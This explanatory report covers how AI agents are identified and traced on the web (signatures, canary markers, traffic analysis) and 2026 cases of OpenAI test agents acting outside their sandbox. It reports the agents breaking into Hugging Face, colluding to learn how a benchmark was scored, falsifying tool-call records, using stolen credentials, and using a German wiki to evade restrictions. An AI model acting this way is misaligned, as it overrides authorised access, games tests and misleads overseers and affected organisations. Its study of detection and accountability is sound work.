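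Even the name of an agent can reveal sensitive information about its user. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to assess what a person's use of each of 12,432 GPTs could reveal about them. By the model's assessment, 3,184 would directly indicate the person's occupation, 159 their religion and 110 something about their health.

The researchers also tried to infer a person's occupation from the set of agents they use. For simulated users in occupations where AI is especially useful, the method's top three guesses included the correct occupational group 73.9% of the time. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1%. The researchers asked these people which agents they would use and simulated the mistakes AgentPrint would make, rather than recording their traffic.

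The result for real people is weaker than it looks, because 33 of the 49 participants belonged to the three largest groups, so always naming those three would have been right 67% of the time. The method's single best guess is better evidence of a privacy risk. It was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing managers, the largest group.

Zhang and colleagues want providers to disclose these risks and investigate stronger defences, such as sending dummy packets or reshaping the traffic. These defences use extra bandwidth or slow down replies. If providers adopted them to protect users, regulators would also find it harder to identify agents from their traffic.

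## How callers are identified

If traffic patterns become harder to interpret, observers will depend more on what callers reveal about who they are. A caller may give a name, a network address, a secret key, an identity document or a cryptographic signature. Some of these are much easier to fake than others, and a website can check fewer of them than a provider can.

### Names and network addresses

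Most web requests have a User-Agent header, in which the software gives its name and version. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that anyone can put another agent's name there. Some honest agents also leave their own name out. For example, an agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. A name in this header doesn't prove a caller's identity by itself, but it gives a site an easy way to recognise callers that want to be recognised.

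A network address is harder to fake, because the site's reply has to reach it. Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, describes how search engines published the names and address ranges of their crawlers so a site could confirm that a visitor calling itself Googlebot came from Google. This worked because Google wanted sites to recognise its crawler.

An address range shows who controls the machines, often a cloud company that rents them to many customers. An agent company can publish a list of the rented addresses it uses, but Meunier and Major note that little ties such a list to the business renting them. Dedicated addresses are expensive to buy and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Operators who want to hide can also change addresses or use proxies, so *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an address leads at best to a hosting company.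 If the agent runs on a customer's laptop, it has the same address as the customer.

### Keys, accounts and identity documents

A provider requires a secret key with each API request, and the account behind the key usually has a payment method. The websites that an agent visits never see the key. Anyone who copies or buys the key can use it, so a valid key doesn't prove that the caller is the account holder. The account may also belong to a reseller, as it did in the cases where Anthropic accused rival laboratories of copying its models.

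A website's own login has a similar weakness. Maynard describes Instinct, a consumer agent that runs on a cloud desktop and signs in to websites with its user's stored credentials. When Instinct logs in, the correct password shows only that the user gave it to the agent at some point.

Identity checks connect an account to a person or company. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as it stood in October 2026, says customers may have to verify a business, a person or both before using certain models and features. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and official documents. A person needs a physical government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have.

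OpenAI has tightened one of these rules. When it introduced the check, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation. This makes a large pool of verified accounts harder to build, because each account needs a different person who is willing or deceived. The rule doesn't affect models that don't require verification.

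Anthropic's ID checks seem to leave out many of the customers who matter most here. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic began checking selected users in April 2026, and that the policy covers its Free, Pro and Max consumer accounts but not Team, Enterprise or API customers. A company running thousands of agents through the API would therefore not face a check, though someone running Claude Code on a Pro plan could. Even so, Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reports that the new requirement could stop businesses in China that had been getting around Anthropic's restrictions on use there.

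A passed identity check proves to the provider, or to the company it uses for checks, that someone showed an acceptable document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names Persona as the company that processes this data for Anthropic. A regulator or website owner learns nothing from the check unless the provider shares the result. The person who verified an account may also not know what an agent is doing with it months later.

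### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for automated callers to prove to a website which service they come from. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a published specification.

1. **The key.** The company generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes in a file on its website. Only the private key can produce signatures that the public key will confirm, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.
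2. **The signature.** Before the agent requests a page from a shop, its software lists some facts about the request: the shop's domain name, the web address that leads to the company's keys, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and the tag "web-bot-auth". It uses the private key to calculate a signature over this list. Three extra headers carry the signature, a description of what it covers, and the web address for the keys.
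3. **The check.** The shop reads that web address and fetches the public key, unless it already has a recent copy. It rebuilds the list from the request it received and uses the public key to test the signature. The test fails if someone has changed any item on the list or signed with a different key.

If the test succeeds, the shop knows that someone holding one of the company's published keys signed those details. Meunier and Major stress that the shop still doesn't know who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one web address and start again under another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest callers that want sites to recognise them.

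A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer sent this request. In its simplest form, it covers the shop's domain name but not the page, so anyone who obtains it can reuse it for any page of that shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts just over three hours. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog post about the protocol. The signer can also limit reuse to one page by signing that page's address.

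Web Bot Auth does not authenticate human users. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to a particular person, because sites could use them to track that person. A company could therefore sign for all its customers with one key, and a shop would see the same kind of signature whether a customer was approving every click or was away. The protocol lets a signer add other signed headers, such as one describing the agent's intent. A company could use such a header to declare that a person had approved the step. The shop would know who made the declaration, which would be useful if it turned out to be false, but would still have to trust the company that it was true.

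The protocol was still a draft in late 2026. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had planned to finish the specification by the end of April, according to *web-bot-auth*. Meunier and Major's September 2026 draft is the first version under the group's name, and it expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

Companies have adopted it unevenly. Cloudflare checks these signatures in its security products, and Akamai has committed to supporting them. OpenAI signs requests from Dots, its consumer agent, when the agent runs in the cloud, but Maynard lists Instinct and Meta's agent, Muse, as giving no verifiable identity. Most web requests are unsigned. Meunier and Major warn site owners that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or trying to hide.

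Dots also shows how easily an agent can stop identifying itself. When it switches from the cloud to the customer's own computer, its requests are no longer signed. Maynard quotes OpenAI's advice to customers to try this switch if a website blocks the cloud browser, so when a site blocks signed agents, some will return unsigned. He doesn't explain why the signature disappears, but one likely reason is that a company can't safely put its private key on every customer's computer.

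### Identifiers for individual agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as an aircraft has a registration number as well as a model name. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to check whether it had a safety certificate, or to find out whom to contact if it had to be shut down. They thought identifiers made most sense for agents that can have a large effect, such as those that move money or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other colleagues, includes identifiers in a larger set of shared systems for attributing agents' actions, shaping their interactions and dealing with harm.

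A website could learn more from an instance identifier than from a company's signature. It could link two visits by the same agent and report that agent to its provider without asking the provider to search every customer. Someone responding to an intrusion would also have a person to contact, though that person might not be monitoring the agent.

Payment companies are developing schemes that can also identify the customer. Akamai describes Know Your Agent, in which an agent registers once, receives an encrypted token and sends it with every request. The token can include information about the person the agent is working for. Akamai has a commercial interest in this scheme because it is a partner of Skyfire, which introduced the underlying payment protocol. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol passes the customer's identity and payment details to the merchant. These schemes suit purchases, where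 the shop normally needs to know who is paying. Someone who only wants to read a page has much less reason to accept them.

*Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related draft, proposes a public file in which a signer states its identity, purpose, keys and expected number of requests. A site could compare the expected number of requests with the actual number, but the stated purpose would be harder to check.

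### Tracing an agent to its account

All these schemes need the operator's cooperation. Chocron and colleagues propose a method that works through the provider instead. An investigator or website owner plants a marker, called a canary, in text that the agent will read. If the agent passes the text to a provider's model, the provider's records link the marker to the account that sent it.

In the invoicing example, the documentation site could put an invented reference number on the page it serves and record when it served the page. The agent's fourth, fifth and sixth requests would each include the number, so the provider would receive it. An authorised investigator then sends the number and a narrow time window to each participating provider, which searches the sessions active in that window. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend the account, or pass the result on for an investigation.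 The investigator does not see other customers' sessions.

In simulated chats where nothing changed the text, the provider used these simple markers to find nearly all the marked conversations, with almost no false matches. But only about a fifth of the markers survived when a second model reworded everything before the main model read it, which an operator can arrange. Ordinary software can also remove markers by accident. Many web agents strip a page down before passing it on, so a number in the visible text is more likely to survive than one in the hidden code.

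When operators try to evade tracing, Chocron and colleagues use markers based on meaning or style. An investigator talking to a suspected scam agent might sound angry and keep returning to one subject. Many innocent conversations have one such trait, so the investigator secretly picks a combination of *k* traits from a longer list. The provider reports any session in which its classifiers detect at least *m* of them. The operator may know the whole list but not which traits the investigator picked.

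In the first version of the study, the researchers planted 20 traits in each chat and required seven matches. The method found almost every marked chat, and over 97% after rewording, but falsely matched about 1% of unmarked ones. For web pages, the researchers planted five traits and required three matches. The method found nearly all the marked pages, and 82% after rewording, with no false matches in about 7,000 pages.

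A revised version tests a more capable opponent, a model that knows the whole list of traits and rewrites each one into a different trait. With nine traits planted in a chat, the method still found 92% of the marked conversations when it required two matches, but only 47% when it required four.

These false-match rates may be too high for a large provider. If 100,000 sessions were active during the time window, a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 innocent matches alongside the one the investigator wants. In the revised chat test, each trait's detector wrongly fired in 0.5% of conversations. If those errors were independent, at least two of the nine detectors would fire on an innocent session with probability 1 − 0.995⁹ − 9 × 0.005 × 0.995⁸ ≈ 0.0009, or in about 88 of the 100,000 sessions. Requiring four matches would remove nearly all of these, but the more capable opponent would then escape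 more than half the time. Chocron and colleagues fairly describe the output as a ranked list for the provider's staff to review. The output is not yet enough to justify suspending an account automatically.

They also argue that an operator who tries to evade the markers has to damage text that the agent needs. To test this, they built an agent on a small open model and gave it website-hacking exercises. When a second copy of the model removed anything that looked like a marker, the agent's success rate fell from 51% to 9%. Even then, 77% of the markers in filenames and 70% of the visible identifiers got through. An operator with a better filtering model might do less damage.

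The evidence that filtering lowers the agent's success rate is weaker for the markers based on meaning and style. With five traits planted, the agent solved 21% of the exercises without any filter and 25% with the filter that was given the list. Each figure comes from only 28 attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference. At the three other settings tested, though, the success rate was lowest with that filter.

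Chocron and colleagues found that the time for an exact-match search grows in proportion to the number of sessions, and that searching the stored tokens takes about half as long as searching the text, but they give no price for a search. Their speed test went up to 13,000 sessions, and all the accuracy tests used simulated records instead of a real provider's. A provider would also have to keep the text of every session, or some of the model's internal data, long enough to search it, because it can't know in advance which session someone will ask about.

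The method fails if the operator runs a model on its own hardware, if the provider refuses to search, or if the provider has agreed not to retain that customer's text. If the agent uses a reseller, the search leads to the reseller's account. A person who pastes the documentation page into a chatbot would also produce a match, so a match doesn't prove that an agent was involved or that it was unattended. The provider would have to read the session to find out more.

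### A false name and a fleet of browsers

Until tracing of this kind exists, most websites have to identify callers by their names, addresses and behaviour. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports two cases from Cequence, a security vendor, that show how misleading names can be.

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error. Someone was testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Anyone measuring agent use by name would have counted the password attack as a surge in agent traffic.

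In the second case, the reverse happened, and automated software presented itself throughout as an ordinary desktop browser. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telecoms company's sites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts.

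When a new browser version came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, as people usually do when each computer updates at its own pace. The suspicious traffic went from almost none on the new version to around 98% in about 48 hours. At an even rate over two weeks, only about 14% of customers would have switched in the first two days. Cequence inferred that a single operator was managing a fleet of cloud browsers and had updated them together.

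The jump is good evidence of central management, because it is hard to see how ordinary customers could have produced it. An employer that updates all its staff's computers at once could cause a similar jump, but that would not explain the rapid growth or the large number of customer accounts. However, this method requires the company to have already separated these requests from the rest and to wait for a browser update. An operator could defeat it by spreading its updates over two weeks. The launch date suggests which company was responsible but doesn't prove it.

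The update also does not show whether customers were watching. They may have typed in the authentication codes themselves, which would mean they were present at least for the login, or the agent may have read the codes from their email. The telecoms company let the traffic continue under monitoring, and the system scored more than 270,000 transactions as automated but not malicious.

Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products. At one consumer brand, it says, behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low for conventional bot detection to catch. Cequence has an interest in giving this advice, and Help Net Security reports no independent check of the figures. Still, an attack on a sign-in page is easy to recognise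 whatever name the software uses, and a site can block it without knowing who is behind it.

### Undeclared agents at Amazon and the banks

University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the AI Agent Index, which reviewed 30 prominent agents using information available up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, though some may do so without documenting it. The researchers also found at least six agents that explicitly use code and network addresses designed to imitate human browsing and get past bot protection.

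Amazon has repeatedly objected to AI agents that do not identify themselves. It threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet, which did not identify itself as an AI agent when it used Amazon's services. According to Maynard, Amazon cut off Meta's Muse on 20 September 2026 after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Amazon now notifies shoppers when Muse tries to buy something on their account.

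Banks followed in October. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October. Citi restricts them, and Schwab stops those that try to move clients' money. Maynard cites an Axios report that banks had found agents in customer accounts, and that some of the agents appeared to go beyond what the customer had asked for. The banks can't easily confirm this from their own records, because the agent signs in with the customer's credentials and the customer's instructions to it are kept elsewhere.

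Bank of America instead requires a person to approve any transfer before money leaves an account. The bank then doesn't have to guess whether anyone is supervising the agent, at least for the step that matters most. This only works if the agent can't give the approval itself, so a confirmation sent to an email account the agent can read would be of little use. The approval also doesn't show whether anyone is supervising the rest of the session.

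A website's refusal to serve an agent does not always indicate a dispute. Users have complained that Yelp, eBay, Zillow and several airlines, among others, turned away Muse and similar agents. Maynard notes that some of these sites had decided to block agents, while others were running older bot controls that react to any automated purchase. He recommends letting agents browse and applying stricter checks at login and payment, which is sensible, although Akamai sells the tools for doing it.

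### Would identification end anonymous use?

People may have good reasons not to tell a website who they are, for example when their agent is looking for a divorce lawyer. If sites start to demand signatures, they could shut out people who use small or home-made agents, or force them to choose a large company that will vouch for them.

Meunier and Major reply that signing is voluntary and that a missing signature gives a site no grounds for treating a visitor differently. They also want keys to represent a company or a role, so that a site learns which service is calling but not which customer is using it. Unsigned agents may still be treated differently, because the same draft lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. If enough large sites did this, agents would in practice have to sign.

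Chocron and colleagues propose another method, in which ordinary operators don't have to register or identify themselves to the sites they visit, and a provider looks for an account only after someone has reported harm. The searches still intrude on privacy, because each one covers every session in the time window, and nearly all of those belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system meant to let a site tell wanted automated traffic from unwanted, and limit how much it accepts, without tying a request to a specific sender. This would be enough for a site that only wants to avoid being overloaded. It would not help someone responding to an intrusion, who has to find the operator to get the agent stopped.

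## Cases from 2026 in which outsiders found unattended agents

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, could see what an intruder had done in their systems but had to look for whoever was running it. Later that year, independent researchers traced thousands of strange posts on a German wiki to OpenAI, and the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a national health portal.

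### Hugging Face: an intruder with no known owner

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a set of related alerts led staff to the break-in. The company concluded in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. It had found many thousands of actions spread across a large number of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The intruder's software also appeared to be built on a framework for security research.

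The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. While stopping the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agent's logs from a machine outside the company that the intruder had used as a base. Most of the recovered information came from these logs, which they matched to their own platform's records. A victim without access to that machine would have had a much less complete record.

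The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That is an average of one action every 11 seconds for 24 hours, which is good evidence of automation. But people could still have been making the main decisions, as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign. The company did not explain in its first post how it had ruled this out.

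Hugging Face could not name the model either. The agents were OpenAI's own, running in an internal test of hacking ability. Most of them used a model that OpenAI had never released, so Hugging Face had no samples of its behaviour to compare with the logs. Hugging Face had considered two possibilities, both wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had defeated, and a freely downloadable model with no restrictions.

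OpenAI did not recognise its own agents at first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, its staff identified an attack on OpenAI's own systems and began to investigate. The next day they asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same.

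The credentials served the same purpose as the markers that Chocron and colleagues want website owners to plant, although nobody had planted them deliberately. Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the operator, both held the same unusual string, so a single conversation was enough to establish whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. That was ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

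Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Other outsiders are likely to have the same problem. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, which they ran on their own hardware, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

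### Checking the outside conclusions from inside

Six weeks after the attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reviewed what had happened inside OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

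OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal system and worked together on ways to cheat.

| Question | Outside conclusion | Inside finding |
|---|---|---|
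| Was it automated? | Yes, an AI agent system carried it out | Correct |
| Did a person direct it? | No | Correct as far as the transcripts show: OpenAI set the test tasks, and agents started the attack |
| How many agents took part? | Early press coverage described one | About 700 |
| Which model? | A commercial model with defeated safeguards, or an unrestricted downloadable one | About 95% an unreleased OpenAI model, about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
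| What was it for? | Stealing the test's solutions | Mainly learning how the test was scored |

Outsiders were best at recognizing automation and worst at counting agents. breached.company (2026) later corrected its coverage, which had described a single agent active over one weekend. Hugging Face's timeline also refers to "the agent". One likely reason for the undercount is that the intruder used the same outside machine as its base throughout, so hundreds of agents could look like one caller. Counting callers by network address would cause the same error for any group of agents that shares a connection.

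The investigation also showed that the attack's coordinators were agents. Some agents made plans and handed out assignments, and others carried them out. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board during the periods when it was active. If Hugging Face had found evidence of a coordinator, it might reasonably have mistaken that agent for a person.

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, which showed that many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. These agents were searching Hugging Face for other runs of the same test, which might show how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face had reasonably inferred that the intruder wanted solutions to hacking benchmarks, because the only customer content it opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with such benchmarks and their solutions. A log of opened files is compatible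 with both explanations.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the intruding agent sent to Hugging Face's cloud services had a setting that only simulates the effect. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is fair for those commands, but caution about deletion doesn't establish good intentions. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description.

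Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. A large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why, even with access to the transcripts and to nine OpenAI researchers. The daily totals could also mislead an outsider, who might easily take the first drop as a sign that an operator had noticed and stepped in.

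Hugging Face's logs could partly fill the gaps in the team's investigation. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the team had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their tool calls, and at least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but an operator's records are still less trustworthy if its agents can change them. After Hugging Face locked the agents out, they had no access to the copies it kept of its own logs.

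Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors, often took a charitable view of the agents it was reviewing, and could have deliberately misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the team says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The findings about the agents' identity and approximate number are fairly reliable. The finding about motive depends more on which material GPT-5.6 Sol selected, though the agents' own messages support it.

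### The German wiki: posts in plain sight

DseWiki is a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents posted about 18,000 messages there under 3,700 different names over six weeks. They exchanged answers to test questions and discussed how to get around restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen revealed this activity in a report on 4 September, which Willison (2026) summarises in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

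The first link dumps appeared on 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or one every 47 seconds. On 19 June, one agent warned the others that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

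The moderator had therefore spotted automated posting within nine days, and didn't need to know whether the software was an AI agent or who owned it to protect the wiki. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have asked either question until late August. Then, after the attack on Hugging Face, Von Arx and colleagues began looking for other agents on the open web. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, and went through its suggestions. The wiki's type of software was second on one of the lists, so with a different list they might have found something else or nothing.

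Each name accounts for about five messages on average, but the number of names doesn't reliably show how many agents there are, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. The total also depends on what researchers count. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica reports 18,000 messages.

Observers also disagreed about what the agents were supposed to be doing. Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking skills, while Willison described a test of web research. The messages fit Willison's account better, because many were about obscure statistics, such as cancer rates in Iowa, and the agents seemed to be sharing answers to beat a time limit.

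### Five clues to the wiki's visitors

Von Arx and colleagues concluded that the agents were probably OpenAI's, but allowed that an outside customer could have been running OpenAI's models. Some of the clues are much more useful than others for distinguishing between these two explanations.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays the Reuters investigation, reports that around half of the names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". These names do little to rule out an OpenAI customer as the operator, because anyone can type a name into a wiki, and a model that OpenAI trained may describe itself as OpenAI's whoever is running it.

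About 98.5% of the edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. A scattered group of pranksters is therefore unlikely to have made them. But Azure has a vast number of customers, many of whom also use OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's web tool fetched some of the pages within minutes of an agent writing them. The timing suggests the readers belonged to the same group as the writers, since few others had any reason to visit new pages on a dormant wiki. The fetches don't show who operated the agents, because either OpenAI or its customers could have had its models fetch the pages.

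Visits from OpenAI's own network addresses came shortly before the activity stopped, and they are the technical clue that points most directly to the company. Someone at OpenAI could have found the wiki, realised what was happening and stopped the agents. But the wiki's log would look the same if OpenAI's staff had been investigating a customer's account before suspending it. Outlook Business, however, reports that OpenAI employees visited after the activity, which would suggest an investigation rather than a shutdown.

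The fifth clue is that thousands of runs were answering the same questions in timed rounds, as they would in a developer's training or testing. A customer could run such a test, but few would have a reason to do it on this scale.

A rough calculation shows that the strength of the clues matters much more than their number. Let *O* be the odds that OpenAI was the operator before considering the clues. For each clue, let *r* be its probability if OpenAI was the operator divided by its probability if a customer was. If the clues are independent given the operator, the odds after considering them are *O* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ and so on. Suppose a customer was initially four times as likely as OpenAI to be the operator, so *O* = 1/4. Suppose also that *r* is 1 for both the names and the web tool, 2 for the Azure addresses and 3 for the visits. The names and the web tool then leave the odds unchanged,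 while the other two clues raise them to 6/4, a probability of 60%. If *r* is 5 for the content, the odds rise to 30/4, or about 88%. These values are invented, and other reasonable ones would give quite different answers.

OpenAI's comments before publication also strongly suggest that it had already looked into the activity in Germany. The company told Reuters that it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen. But its spokesperson also said that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and the company cited its own analysis in disputing an outside expert's description of the activity as a hacking attempt.

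The day after the report appeared, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026). This ruled out the possibility that the agents were an outside customer's. The confirmation came 104 days after the first link dumps, and Reuters's sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

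The confirmation also largely settled whether the agents were unattended. Until then, the operator might have been a hostile customer who read and approved every post, including those about avoiding restrictions. OpenAI had no motive to do that, and it called the behaviour unintended, so its staff were very unlikely to have been approving the posts as they were made.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own but did not comment on the details, according to a report by the German press agency DPA carried in 24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, someone there knew about the problem well before the weeks that Reuters's sources mention, though senior staff may not have, since one engineer can stop a run without telling them. The run may also have ended on its own. The stop on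 12 July is unexplained too, so the one on 22 June may not show that OpenAI intervened.

### Searching for more sites

Other people began looking for traces of the same agents within hours of the report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own agent. He had it search the web for the names and phrases that the wiki agents had reused, and soon shared sites that were not in the report. According to Fortune (2026), researchers had identified twelve more sites by 9 September, including a chemistry wiki and text-sharing sites.

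Reuters spoke to several of these investigators. Many had matched strings of data on the German wiki to identical strings posted elsewhere around the same time. Others relied on similar usernames, the same obscure questions, or addresses that led to Azure. The investigators' counts differed, but all agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites. Reuters could not verify every claim.

An identical long string is the best of these clues, because two unrelated programs would hardly ever produce the same one by chance. A similar username is weaker evidence, and a shared question is weaker still, since someone else may have their own reason to ask about cancer in Iowa.

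All of these clues became much weaker evidence once the researchers published their data. From 4 September, anyone could copy a name and a phrase from the German wiki and post them on another site, as a joke or to embarrass OpenAI. The searchers also sent out their own agents, whose visits may appear in the logs of the sites they were checking. A match from June is therefore much better evidence than one from late September, as long as the date is reliable. A date typed into a post proves nothing, but a visitor would find it hard to forge a site's server log or a copy that a web archive saved before publication.

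The overlap between the investigators' lists could be used to estimate how many sites they all missed, but the estimate would tend to be too low, perhaps by a lot. If one team finds *n*₁ sites, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. With invented lists of 12 and 10 sites and 8 in common, the estimate is 15, one more than the 14 that the two teams found between them. The formula assumes that teams search independently and that every site is equally easy to find. The investigators started from the same published names and phrases, so they would tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones.

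Site owners can find agents without this matching if the agents cause enough trouble. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported agents that had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool without breaking into it, and sent the foundation's servers millions of requests. The foundation attributed the agents to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026). As at Hugging Face, the site's operator discovered and reported the agents itself. Millions of requests are hard to overlook because somebody has to pay for the extra load.

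### One visit to an Australian health portal

The third case produced no such load. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The prime minister then made it public. CPO Magazine reports that the agent found and exploited an apparently serious weakness in the health agency's systems, and that people believe this was the first time an AI agent independently breached a national government's system.

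It may only be the first that anyone has noticed. Like Hugging Face, the agency ran the system that the agent entered, but the government seems to have learned of the access from OpenAI. It is not publicly known what the portal's logs had recorded by then. The portal may not have recorded the relevant requests, or it may have recorded them as ordinary visits, so that an analyst could have read every line without suspecting an agent. It is also possible that the portal's software raised an alert and somebody took it for routine probing, much as the moderator in Germany took the agents' posts for spam.

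The agency would need a different remedy in each case. If the requests were never recorded, it needs better logging, because researchers' tests for telling agents from people would have no data to analyse. If the requests were recorded but looked ordinary, the portal needs a way to recognise misuse of the weakness, whether by a person or an agent. If there was an alert, the agency already had the evidence and needs someone to follow up alerts.

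The delay could also make OpenAI's account harder to check. The agency could use the time and source address of the access to find the requests in its own logs, but only if it still has those logs. A system that deletes its logs after 30 or 60 days would have lost the entries for 18 June before the government heard anything, leaving the government to rely on OpenAI's description of what its agent did. By contrast, the German wiki's public history was still available three months later, so strangers could study the agents' posts.

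OpenAI took six to ten weeks to learn of the access, and then ten days to about six weeks to tell the government. In its September statement on the wikis, the company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, testing and use. Official inquiries into the incidents have since begun, but in June and July it was largely up to OpenAI whether an affected organisation heard anything.

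### Which cases come to light

The agents in the two cases that outsiders discovered made little effort to hide from people. They posted on a public website, often under OpenAI's name. In the Hugging Face case, wherever Wijk and colleagues saw agents reason about falsifying their records, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Still, Hugging Face had to decrypt commands and separate real activity from decoys, and the wiki agents discussed avoiding detection and impersonating moderators. These precautions did not keep a motivated investigator from finding the agents.

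The affected sites had also kept useful records. Hugging Face had a security team and a detection system, and after some effort it obtained the intruder's logs. DseWiki had an edit history that anyone could read. Someone also had to look, and a few researchers examined the wiki only because the Hugging Face attack had made them curious.

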